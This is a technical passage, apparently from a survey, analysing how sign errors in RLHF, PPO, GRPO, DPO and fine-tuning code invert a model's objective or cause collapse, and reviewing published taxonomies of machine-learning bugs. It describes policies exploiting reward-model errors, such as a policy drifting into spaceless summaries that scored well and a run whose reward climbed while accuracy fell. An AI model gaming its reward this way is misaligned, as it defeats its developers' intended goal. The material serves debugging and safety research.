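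Removing the penalty has a similar effect, but more slowly. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The policy gets there gradually. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between any two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with time under idealised training. If the rate equals the difference in their rewards, then after time t the policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(t · r), which is the earlier formula with 1/t in place of β. Stopping early therefore works like a penalty, so a reversed reward with no penalty could first produce a fluent inverted model whose output later degenerates.

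A very small β offers little more protection against collapse than none. The best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model does, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses this to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, but that probability can be negligible. With β at 0.001, the example GX-Chen and colleagues use, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10 to the power of 43. They conclude that the policy effectively has one answer left.

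Errors in the reward model can outweigh a larger β too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, where a few responses get scores that are wrong by an enormous amount. To overtake a near-certain response, one with a reference probability of one in a billion must score about 10 points higher when β is 0.5, but only 0.6 points higher when β is 0.03. When the score is reversed, errors at the bottom of the scale matter most, and developers have the least reason to look for errors there.

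Runs without a penalty support the worry about fluency, though not uniformly. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without one easily collapsed and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, describes nonsensical and repetitive output in runs without a penalty. Because a β of 0.001 made the reward level off, the developers dropped the penalty and tightly limited the size of each update, which worked. The rewards in both papers had the right sign. With a reversed reward and no penalty, nothing in the objective would favour readable text, and the outcome would depend on limits on update size and on when someone stopped the run.

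## Where in the code the sign is lost: reward model, advantage, loss, penalty and scaling

A sign error in RLHF tends to leave a fluent model with the opposite goal if it reverses only the reward model's score, and to produce gibberish if it reverses the KL penalty as well. Which of the two happens depends on the line that contains the mistake, because each line hands its result to the next. Cut down to its essentials, the PPO version of the pipeline looks like this:

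```
rm_loss   = -log(sigmoid(r(preferred) - r(rejected)))  # trains the reward model

score     = r(response)
drift     = log_policy - log_reference
reward    = score - beta * drift
advantage = reward - baseline
loss      = -(advantage * log_policy)                  # trains the policy
```

`log_policy` and `log_reference` are the log probabilities that the two models give the response, and `baseline` is the expected reward. A stray minus sign in the `score` line reverses only the score, while one in the `advantage` line reverses both the score and the penalty.

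### The reward model

Swapping the preferred and rejected columns inverts the objective but leaves the text fluent, because all the later code, including the penalty, still works as designed.

Losing the minus sign in front of `rm_loss` also reverses the ranking, but more strongly than swapping the labels does. Let d be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. With swapped labels, the gradient on d shrinks as the model learns the wrong ranking, and at d = −3 it is about a tenth of its size at d = 0. With the minus sign missing, the gradient at d = −3 is almost twice its size at d = 0. This loss has no lower bound, so training keeps driving the scores apart for as long as it runs.

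The next step determines whether the scores stay exaggerated. Ziegler and colleagues train the reward model for a single pass through the labels and then rescale its scores. As Hugging Face explains, the code multiplies each score by the target standard deviation divided by the measured one. Dividing by the measured deviation removes the exaggeration, but the factor is always positive, so the inversion remains. In its reproduction of a later OpenAI project on summarisation, Hugging Face only shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average zero. An exaggerated spread would remain after that shift and act like a smaller β.

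A reversed reward model prefers the worse output only as often as the original preferred the better one. In that reproduction, the one-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human labellers on 63% of validation pairs, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one on 69%. If the larger model were trained on swapped labels, it would presumably favour the worse summary about 69% of the time, so the policy would be trained towards a rather noisy version of the opposite goal.

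An error this early also does not affect hand-written rules that a later sign error could reverse, such as the GPT-2 code's fixed penalty for unfinished sentences.

Published formulas are poor evidence of sign errors in the code. Ziegler and colleagues print their loss without its minus sign, and Hugging Face's walk-through of their code adds β times the drift to the score instead of subtracting it. Code written the second way would reward the policy for drifting, but Hugging Face's learning curves match OpenAI's almost exactly, so its program must have the right sign. Someone who copies the formula could still introduce the error.

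### The advantage

Writing `baseline - reward` in place of `reward - baseline` reverses the advantage. In the PPO code above, `reward` already contains the penalty, so the policy now earns credit for drifting away from the reference model, and the likely result is gibberish. GRPO usually arranges the terms differently:

```
advantage = (score - group_mean) / group_std
loss      = -(advantage * log_policy) + beta * kl_loss
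```

Here the advantage contains only the score. If its sign is reversed, `kl_loss` still pulls the policy towards ordinary text, so the café's model learns to write well-formed insults. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, call the two arrangements "combined" and "decoupled", and point out that the kind of penalty PPO uses can also be a separate term. A programmer therefore can't infer the outcome from the algorithm's name and has to check the code. The decoupled form is better protected against collapse, which also makes a reversed advantage harder to notice.

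Many current pipelines have no penalty to reverse. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 trained them without one, and that recipes for models that use tools now mostly limit drift from the policy that generated the samples. In such a pipeline, a reversed advantage reverses only the score, and the policy may pursue the inverted objective fluently for a time before it degenerates.

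Adding the baseline instead of subtracting it does little harm, though it looks just as serious. Liu and colleagues prove that adding any number that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities sum to 1, so an equal push on every response cancels out. The bug does make updates noisier, because subtracting the baseline is meant to keep individual updates small.

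### The PPO loss and its clip

PPO takes several training steps on each batch of responses. To stop the policy from moving too far on old data, it tracks the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2:

```
objective = min(ratio * advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage)
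loss      = -objective
```

Taking the smaller quantity makes the clip one-sided. The clip cancels the update when the ratio has moved far enough in the direction that improves the objective, but leaves it unchanged when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so the update can always correct the policy.

Reversing the advantage before this code runs gives the policy the wrong direction, but the clip adapts to that direction and still stops it at the edge. Deleting the minus sign from the last line is worse. The policy then moves in the direction that makes the objective fall, which is the side the clip leaves open. For a good response, with an advantage of +1, the three versions behave as follows:

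| Ratio | Correct code | Reversed advantage | Reversed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | no push | pushes down | no push |
| 1.0 | pushes up | pushes down | pushes down |
| 0.7 | pushes up | no push | pushes down |

At a ratio of 0.7, clipping stops the reversed advantage from lowering the probability of a good response any further, but the reversed loss keeps lowering it. The reversed loss also keeps pushing the ratio for a bad response up past 1.2.

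Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that the clip has exactly the same effect on training as a KL penalty whose strength varies by sample and which switches on abruptly at the clip boundary. With the loss reversed, this penalty applies on the side that the policy is moving away from.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the clip, using correct signs throughout. They used seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at 0.2. With neither a clip nor a penalty, it averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the robot far worse than random. A reversed loss also leaves the updates unrestrained, and it pushes them in the wrong direction.

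The difference between the two bugs can still be small in practice. On the first step after the policy generates a batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect, so a pipeline that takes one step per batch would behave identically under both. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch, but when Hugging Face reran their code, the clip affected only about 0.5% of the ratios early in training. The clip also doesn't prevent inversion, because each new batch resets the ratios to 1. A response that loses 20% of its probability on every batch has lost almost 90% after ten batches.

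Dropping the minus sign can do more damage if it applies to a sum of several terms. Schulman and colleagues take the clipped objective, subtract the value function's squared error and add an entropy bonus. Without the minus sign in front of this whole sum, training also maximizes the value function's error and penalizes variety in the model's outputs. Squared error has no upper limit, so maximizing it should be enough to wreck the model's language in designs where the value function shares parameters with the policy.

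### Direct preference optimisation

The usual DPO loss is

−log σ(β · (g(preferred) − g(rejected)))

where g is the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Replacing β with −β gives the same number as swapping the two responses, so a negative β in DPO is exactly equivalent to swapped labels.

In RLHF a negative β reverses the penalty and leads to gibberish. In DPO it reverses the preference instead, because DPO derives its loss from the formula for the best policy, reference × exp(r / β) / Z, where a negative β flips the sign of the exponent and leaves the reference model unchanged. In the café example, DPO would train toward the policy that sends the cruel reply 98% of the time. Passing the policy and the reference model to the function in the wrong order has the same result, because it changes the sign of every g.

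A negative β does not invert the objective if the DPO loss has an extra factor of 1/β in front, as in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The sign then changes in two places, so training still favours the preferred response. But the loss no longer has a lower bound, and the push towards that response grows when it should fade. Deleting the minus sign from the usual loss also removes the lower bound, but training then favours the rejected response and probably ends in collapse if it goes on for long.

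Even correct DPO protects fluency less than the formula suggests, because it controls only the gap between two responses. In Hugging Face's summarisation runs, g generally fell for the preferred summaries as well as the rejected ones. Probability was moving to texts outside the file, and the loss does not directly control which texts gain it.

### The supervised loss

Reversing the sign of the loss in supervised fine-tuning makes every answer in the training data less likely. Researchers do this, called gradient ascent, on purpose to make a model forget private or copyrighted text, so there is good evidence about what the bug would do.

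Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model they had first trained on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make the model forget some of these authors. When they targeted 1% of them, gradient ascent came closest to the intended result at the sixth training step and deteriorated sharply after that. In their standalone test, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse".

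Reversing the sign of the loss on a fixed file of answers doesn't produce an inverted objective, for two reasons. First, the reversed loss trains the model only to avoid the answers in the file, and nearly all other possible strings of tokens are nonsense. Second, the reversed loss has no lower bound, and each step pushes against an answer as hard as before even when the answer has become practically impossible. In reinforcement learning, the policy stops writing a response that training has made rare, which ends the push against it, but a fixed file presents the same answers on every pass.

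Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the DPO loss term for the rejected answer, and in this setting the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO multiplies each gradient by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 1, the weight is 18% for an answer that has become ten times less likely and 0.2% for one that has become a thousand times less likely.

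Gradient ascent can still fail when a term is added to protect other text. Zhang and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on the authors they wanted the model to remember, and performance still dropped soon after its peak. A protective term of fixed strength can be outweighed by one that grows without limit. NPO with the same protective training did much better. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, and answered other questions correctly. This is close to an inverted objective, but it required a carefully designed loss.

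Some earlier unlearning methods rewarded the model for diverging from its starting point on the text to be forgotten, which amounts to deliberately reversing the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues advise against this. The divergence exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off under negative preference optimization (NPO), and the model trained with NPO still produced readable output.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO reduces to gradient ascent as β approaches zero. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still describes catastrophic degradation as the result of running gradient ascent for too long. A reversed supervised loss is therefore among the easier sign errors to notice if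 someone reads the output.

### Penalties that do not penalise

The KL penalty can fail without anyone typing a wrong sign. A program can't compute the divergence exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses the policy has just written. With x for the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, the common estimators are:

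- k1 = −log x
- k2 = ½ (log x)²
- k3 = x − 1 − log x

The average of k1 equals the true divergence, and so does the average of k3, which usually varies less from sample to sample. A programmer can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it is just a number, or add it to the loss, where the software works out how changing the parameters would change it. Liu and colleagues show that either choice amounts to a push on the probability of each sampled response. Their formulas give these values before multiplying by β, where a positive number makes the response rarer:

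| Use of the estimator | Response now 10 times likelier than under the reference model | Response now 10 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| k2 as loss (correct) | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| k1 as loss | 1 | 1 |
| k3 as loss | 0.9 | −9 |
| k3 in the reward | 1.4 | 6.7 |

A working penalty makes overused responses rarer and neglected ones more common. With k1 as a loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient and every response gets the same push. As with the added baseline, equal pushes cancel on average, so the penalty only adds noise, and reversing its sign would have no effect on average.

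Liu and colleagues checked this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k1 as a loss and a large β of 0.5. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and reports that some runs became unstable, most of them with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One would expect both results from added noise, which a run may or may not tolerate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes a small simulation in which the divergence went up, although this term was supposed to reduce it, probably because the noise made the parameters wander. The bug is easy to miss because the logged value of k1 is still a valid estimate of the divergence.

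Using k3 in the reward is more dangerous. If the policy has almost stopped writing something that the reference model would write, a correct penalty gives it a bonus for writing that text. With k3 it gets a large deduction instead, so the sign is wrong for the text that the penalty should preserve. Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their derivation, which shows that, on average, the term reduces the KL divergence in the usual direction but increases the divergence measured from the reference model to the policy. They trained two models this way with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value.

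When k3 is used as a loss, as is usual in GRPO, the penalty's gradient has the right sign but the wrong size. Tang and Munos show that this loss minimises the divergence from the reference model to the policy, which changes the best policy. Their formula for that policy gives the café's kind reply a probability of 89% instead of 98%. With the score reversed, the cruel reply gets 89%. Word salad gets 0.4% in both cases, so a GRPO pipeline with this penalty can still produce a fluent inverted model. Shah and colleagues found that training with k3 as a loss was stable, though models trained with k1 in the reward did better on their tests.

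### When β adjusts itself

The controller that adjusted β on some GPT-2 runs comes down to two lines:

```
error = clip(kl / target - 1, -0.2, 0.2)
beta  = beta * (1 + 0.1 * error)
```

When the penalty has the right sign, this adjustment keeps the divergence near its target. With the sign reversed, raising β increases the divergence, which raises β again. Training begins with a divergence of zero, so β shrinks at first and the score mostly determines what the policy learns. Once the score has moved the policy past the target, the divergence stays above it and β keeps rising. At the limit of 2% per step, β grows by a factor of about seven in 100 steps and about 20,000 in 500. By then the score has little effect, and the policy is training almost entirely to write text that is improbable under the reference model.

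For PPO, Schulman and colleagues proposed a more abrupt rule that doubles β whenever the divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target. They note that the starting value of β hardly matters because the rule corrects it quickly. With a reversed penalty, ten doublings would multiply β by about a thousand.

A sign error inside the controller has the opposite result. If `error` has the wrong sign but the penalty is correct, the low divergence at the start makes β rise, which keeps the divergence low and makes β rise again. The policy stays close to the reference model and learns almost nothing. β cannot become negative in either case, because each step multiplies it by a number between 0.98 and 1.02.

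These runaways mostly happen in older code. Lambert notes that developers now prefer a small fixed β or none, and that the widely used TRL library no longer has an adaptive controller.

### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every score by a positive number cannot invert a goal, since the best response is still the best. It does change the ratio r/β, which decides how far the policy will go for a higher score. Suppose that the café's reward model wrongly gives word salad a score of +1.5, above the kind reply's +1. With β at 0.5, the best policies are:

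| Scores multiplied by | Kind | Cruel | Word salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |

At the normal reward scale, the reference model assigns word salad such a low probability that the reward model's mistake has little effect. When the reward is multiplied by ten, the mistake outweighs that low probability and the model collapses into word salad. If the reward model had scored word salad at 0, as in the original example, the larger scale would only have made the model kind nearly all the time. A scaling bug causes collapse only when the reward model overrates some kind of nonsense.

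Reward models do overrate odd text. In two of Hugging Face's one-billion-parameter runs, every sign was correct, but the policy drifted to divergences of about 50 and 85 and began writing summaries without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The total reward, including the penalty, was higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

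The ratio can also change while β stays the same. In that project, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the same β of 0.05 restrained the larger model less. GRPO divides the scores by each group's standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty. In a group of 64 answers, this doubles the scores if half the answers are right and multiplies them by eight if only one is. Relative to the scores, the penalty is then a quarter as strong as when half are right.

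The GPT-2 code divides the whole reward, including the penalty, by its standard deviation, so the ratio of the penalty to the rest of the reward stays the same. It does this by multiplying by `rsqrt`, which returns one over the square root. A reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether the code should divide by `rsqrt` instead. That change would multiply the reward by its standard deviation and make large rewards even larger, which would be a serious bug but could not invert the objective.

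A negative scaling factor inverts the reward. A developer might introduce one by typing a stray minus sign, or create the same effect by passing an error rate or another quantity that should be minimized as the reward. If the sign flips before the code subtracts the penalty, the model stays fluent and pursues the opposite goal. If it flips after the subtraction, the penalty changes sign as well.

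### Defects and their expected outcomes

The outcomes below assume a single bug in otherwise working code. Most are inferred from the mathematics. Experiments support the entries for the supervised loss, k1 used as a loss, and k3.

| Defect | What it affects | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped preferred and rejected labels | Score reversed | Inverted objective |
| Lost minus sign in the reward-model loss | Score reversed and exaggerated | Inverted objective, with a risk of collapse if nothing rescales the scores |
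| Negative factor on the score, or a cost used as a reward | Score reversed | Inverted objective |
| Reversed advantage, penalty inside the reward | Score and penalty reversed | Collapse, perhaps after a fluent inverted phase |
| Reversed advantage, penalty as a separate loss term | Score reversed | Inverted objective |
| Reversed advantage, no penalty | Score reversed | Inverted objective at first, possible collapse later |
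| Baseline added instead of subtracted | Nothing on average | Intended goal, noisier training |
| Reversed PPO policy loss | Same terms as a reversed advantage, and the clip stops working | Same as a reversed advantage, with a higher risk of collapse |
| Reversed sum of all PPO loss terms | Value function's error and entropy bonus reversed too | Collapse |
| Negative β in DPO's usual loss | Preference reversed | Inverted objective |
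| Lost minus sign in the DPO loss | Preference reversed, loss without a floor | Inverted objective, then probably collapse |
| Reversed supervised loss | Every example reversed | Collapse |
| k1 as a loss | Penalty has no average effect | Same as training without a penalty |
| k3 in the reward | Penalty reversed for text the policy has stopped writing | Collapse |
| k3 as a loss | Different form of the penalty | Intended goal, less strongly enforced in the café example |
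| Reversed penalty with adaptive β | Penalty reversed and growing | Collapse |
| Reversed error in the β controller | Penalty grows without limit | Model learns almost nothing |
| Scores multiplied by a large positive number | r/β too high | Intended goal exaggerated, or collapse if the reward model overrates nonsense |
| Scores multiplied by a small positive number | r/β too low | Model learns little |

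## What published bug taxonomies record

Mathematics can predict what a sign error would do, but not how often programmers make one. Since 2018, software engineers have collected hundreds of real bugs from machine-learning programs and sorted them into taxonomies, or systems of named categories. Several categories could include a bug that inverts an objective, but none is specifically for reversed signs, and the researchers' selection rules would probably have excluded many such bugs.

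### How researchers collected the bugs

Most of the studies use two public sites: Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions, and GitHub, which stores programs with their change histories and users' problem reports, known as issues. *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Yuhao Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an early example, covers 175 bugs from these sites, all in programs built with Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. The bugs are sorted by seven root causes, such as wrongly shaped data, misuse of the library and a badly chosen model structure, and by four symptoms.

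Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) studied bugs involving five libraries in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*. They found 970 bugs in 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub changes with "fix" in the title, and recorded each bug's type, root cause and effect. About two-thirds of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program. Another 12% caused what they call incorrect functionality, where the program runs without an error but does something unexpected. An inverted objective would belong in that category or under "bad performance", their label for models that train but give poor results. The mix of effects varies a lot between libraries. Of the 46 bugs in GitHub fixes involving Torch, the forerunner of today's PyTorch, 42% caused incorrect functionality and only 16% caused a crash.

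*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) sorts 375 faults into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and the use of library functions. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, of which only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. The other 226 faults came from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

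In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) studied bugs that raise no error. They started with 1,168 closed issues about Keras, TensorFlow's simpler interface, and kept 77 bugs that were silent, reproducible and fixed. These faults were in the library itself, so they could affect any program that used it. Wrong calculations made up 30%, wrongly applied settings 21%, misleading on-screen messages 19%, and changes to a model during saving or reloading 13%. The researchers rated each bug on a four-level scale, from a cosmetic display fault to one that changes the model's results, and put 13 of the wrong calculations at the most severe level. Of the 103 developers who answered their survey, 73% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that stop a program.

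The first taxonomy for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, is much smaller. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) reviewed 761 posts and issues and identified 27 faults of 11 types. Three types concern the program's interaction with its environment, the game or simulator it acts in. Two concern exploration, four concern how networks are updated, and two concern the network's output.

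Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, built on that taxonomy with 2,787 posts and arrived at 48 fault types. They kept five of the 11 earlier types, renamed one and dropped five. Their reasons for dropping a type included that it affected only people writing an algorithm from scratch, was an ordinary coding error, or had no evidence in their posts. "Wrong calculation of gradients", the earlier type closest to a sign error, doesn't appear in their taxonomy.

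They also added a category for the reward function, the part of the code that defines the goal. The first taxonomy of reinforcement-learning faults had left this out. Three people surveyed for it had suggested including problems with how developers define the task, its reward or its evaluation, but Nikanjam and colleagues decided that these were not directly faults in the program.

### Newer studies of language-model code

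No taxonomy of bugs in RLHF code seems to have been published yet, but two studies come close. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines closed issues with accepted fixes in three frameworks for large language models, and *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also draws on issues from DeepSpeed, a widely used framework. These frameworks mainly spread training over many processors, so most of their bugs do not directly involve the reward.

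*TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in distributed training, gives a better idea of the silent bugs. The tool's developers reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two NVIDIA libraries, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In some of these bugs, an operation received input that was out of date, wrongly scaled or wrongly laid out. The developers describe effects such as lower accuracy.

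Individual reports about libraries for RLHF and similar training are more informative. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies two bugs in OpenRLHF's supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with both bugs averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. Correcting how the code combined the losses raised this to 49.1, and correcting the optimiser as well raised it to 53.4, close to the 53.8 obtained with a different library. The model trained with both bugs had still learned the intended task, but less well. The bugs did damage without any visible gibberish or error, because other researchers had used such weakened models as baselines for their own methods, which therefore looked better than they were.

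*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a silent GRPO bug in Hugging Face's TRL library. The code adjusts the KL penalty, the term that keeps a policy fluent, with a ratio of two probabilities that it should compute separately for each token. Runs that used a sequence-level setting trained with the wrong gradients for the penalty. The loss fell normally, the reward rose as expected and benchmark scores looked plausible, so nobody knows how many runs the bug affected. Because a ratio of probabilities is always positive, using the wrong one could make the penalty too strong or too weak but couldn't reverse it.

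*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, is the closest thing to a catalogue of failures in this kind of training. It covers reinforcement learning with verifiers on one or a few GPUs and arranges the failures by symptom. In one run the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which suggests that training was optimizing something other than accuracy. For runs where the reward stays at 0, the book recommends checking the extractor, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text, among the first things. An extractor that missed every answer would leave the model with nothing to learn from, but one that missed only some correct answers would make training treat those as failures. The book draws on one person's experience, so it can show that a failure happens but not how common it is.

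### The outcome to expect from each category

The taxonomies rarely record how a trained model behaved, so the sorting below is an inference from their category descriptions. "Collapse" also has a looser meaning here, because most of the programs they cover classified pictures or played games and produced no text. The nearest equivalent to gibberish is a network whose parameters grow out of control until its output has little to do with its input.

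| Expected outcome | Categories in the taxonomies |
|---|---|
| Crash | Data of the wrong shape or type, most changes to library functions |
| Little or nothing learned | Missing exploration, unsuitable optimiser or learning rate, too few training steps, rewards that come too rarely |
| Collapse | Badly chosen starting parameters, an advantage normalised over too few samples, networks updated too often or too seldom |
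| Displaced objective | Unsuitable loss function, incomplete or badly weighted reward, wrong balance between immediate and later rewards, labels that are wrong for one kind of example |
| Inverted objective | Labels swapped throughout, or a reversed sign in the loss, reward, update rule or gradients |

Bugs in the same category can have different outcomes. A wrongly calculated loss, for example, can crash the program, train the model towards the wrong objective, or train it towards the opposite of the intended one. Four categories in particular could produce the outcomes in the last two rows. The studies contain real examples from each, but no one describes any of them as a sign error.

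Humbatova and colleagues distinguish between choosing an unsuitable loss function and calculating one incorrectly. One interviewee needed a more balanced loss because the model predicted one class very well and the rest badly. This objective was displaced, because the model had learned what the loss rewarded and the loss didn't match what its developer wanted. A missing minus sign in a custom loss would count as an incorrect calculation. In their follow-up survey of 21 people, 65% had met a loss-function fault, and 85% of those rated such faults major or critical.

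Thomas and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose reward encourages movement and penalises vibration and energy use. Developers set the weights of these terms by hand, which is hard to do well. Giving the vibration term a plus sign would invert only that part of the goal, so the robot might still walk but shake as much as it could.

A subtler fault in the same category involves reward shaping, in which developers add hints to help an agent learn. They can give every state a number, its potential Φ, and pay the agent for each rise in potential. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the payments over a whole attempt add up to

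Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because everything in between cancels. When the last state's potential is always zero, the agent can't affect this total, so the hints leave the goal alone. If the programmer forgets to set it to zero, the agent earns extra for finishing wherever the potential is highest. The program runs, the agent learns, and it pursues a goal that nobody intended.

The reward totals that developers monitor can also be wrong. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a report that RLlib, a reinforcement-learning library, added up only one agent's rewards when several agents shared a module. A developer who used that total to choose the best version of a team would be selecting for one agent's reward, not the whole team's.

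**Labels.** Humbatova and colleagues found only one case of wrong labels among the 149 faults they took from GitHub and Stack Overflow, but they found 12 through interviews. They explain that people can't usually solve training problems by posting a question online. Public records therefore contain very few examples of wrong labels, although swapping labels is the most direct way to invert an objective. Most of the 12 were probably scattered labelling mistakes, which would weaken the objective rather than invert it.

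**Update rules and gradients.** Nikanjam and colleagues list 11 faulty programs from their sources. Seven performed badly, two learned unstably and two stopped with an error. One of the seven used a wrong equation for Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible action. The recorded fix is only to change the equation, so the mistake could have been a sign error or many other things. Of the 19 people who answered their survey, 17 had encountered a wrong update rule and 13 had encountered wrongly calculated gradients, but these categories are broad. Thomas and colleagues, who kept the update-rule category, give the example of a learning rate that shrinks too quickly, which would only stop learning early.

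The 2021 study also introduced DRLinter, a program that looks for faults in reinforcement-learning code without running it. It found 75% of the faults in six of the real programs and raised no false alarms. DRLinter checks whether the expected parts of a program are present and connected, which a stray minus sign doesn't change, and it doesn't cover wrongly calculated gradients.

### Why a sign error would seldom appear

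Bug researchers usually leave out ordinary programming mistakes because they want to know what is special about machine learning. When Humbatova and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen items from GitHub, 97 were false positives, mostly generic programming bugs. Their example of a generic bug is a loop that stops at the wrong point. Researchers applying the same rule could easily exclude a minus sign lost during refactoring, however strange its effect on the model. They might have excluded the GPT-2 error of 2019 too. That error arose when a team reorganised its own code, so it would also have fit poorly in the 2024 taxonomy, which concentrates on people using reliable, ready-made algorithms.

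The bugs also had to be public and solved. Nikanjam and colleagues found 2,072 Stack Overflow questions about reinforcement learning and discarded 1,743 because they had no accepted answer. They also removed cases whose cause remained unclear. Tambon and colleagues required a fix and a way to reproduce each bug, which is rarely possible for a long and expensive training run. These rules make the classifications more reliable, but they favour bugs that somebody noticed, understood and reported.

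The absence of sign errors from the published examples is weak evidence that they are rare, because developers can fix obvious bugs without reporting them and fail to notice others. One LessWrong participant had reversed a reward many times and watched the program learn nothing, and presumably fixed each mistake without filing a report. A developer in the silent-bug survey wrote of wrongly applied settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway."

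A sign error might be hard to recognise even if a study recorded it, because the studies sort bugs by cause, location or symptom. Humbatova and colleagues say they looked at root causes, not effects. Islam and colleagues record effects, but their "bad performance" category covers both a model that has learned nothing and one that has learned the opposite of what was intended. The top level of the silent-bug scale, for results completely different from those expected, also covers both.

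One of the silent bugs shows why a single score is not enough to identify a fault. A user trained a tiny network to sort four points into two classes, reached 100% accuracy, saved the model, reloaded it and got 50%. Tambon and colleagues put the bug at the top level and attribute it to altered weights. But the printed loss was still zero after reloading, which is possible only if the network was almost certain of the right answers. Presumably the model was intact and the program was calculating its accuracy wrongly. A network that had reversed its answers would have scored 0% with a very large loss.

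The 2018 and 2019 studies are also dated. They came out before RLHF was common, and two of the five libraries in the larger study, Caffe and Theano, have since fallen out of use. The two reinforcement-learning taxonomies are more recent, but they deal mostly with games and simulated machines, where the reward usually has to teach the whole skill. They contain almost nothing about systems that, like GPT-2, are already capable when reward training begins.

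### Planting bugs on purpose

Researchers can make up for the shortage of reports by creating the bugs themselves. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small, realistic change to a working program, and developers run their tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If the results differ from the original's, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are.

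Earlier tools for deep learning made a narrow range of changes. Humbatova and colleagues compared two published sets of changes with their taxonomy and found a match for only six of the 92 fault types. One match was a change that introduces label errors. Thomas and colleagues instead used real reinforcement-learning faults to propose 15 kinds of change, called mutation operators, and built eight of them into a tool, also named μPRL. The eight alter settings such as the length of training, the minimum amount of exploration, the reward for unpredictable behaviour and the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. None of the eight flips a sign. Two other proposed operators would make rewards less frequent or change their scale, but the researchers didn't implement them because they need special code for each task.

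Reinforcement learning depends so much on chance that two agents trained with identical code can behave differently. The researchers therefore trained ten normal agents and ten mutants for each version of a planted bug, using the same random seeds for both. Each test placed an agent at a starting position in a simulator, and the agent either succeeded or failed. The researchers counted the bug as killed if at least half of the pairs showed a statistically significant difference, leaving out pairs in which the mutant did better.

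They then compared two sets of tests. The weak set used starting positions that the normal agent handled comfortably, while the strong set used positions where a neural network predicted failure. Useful planted bugs should expose the difference, which the researchers measured as

sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score

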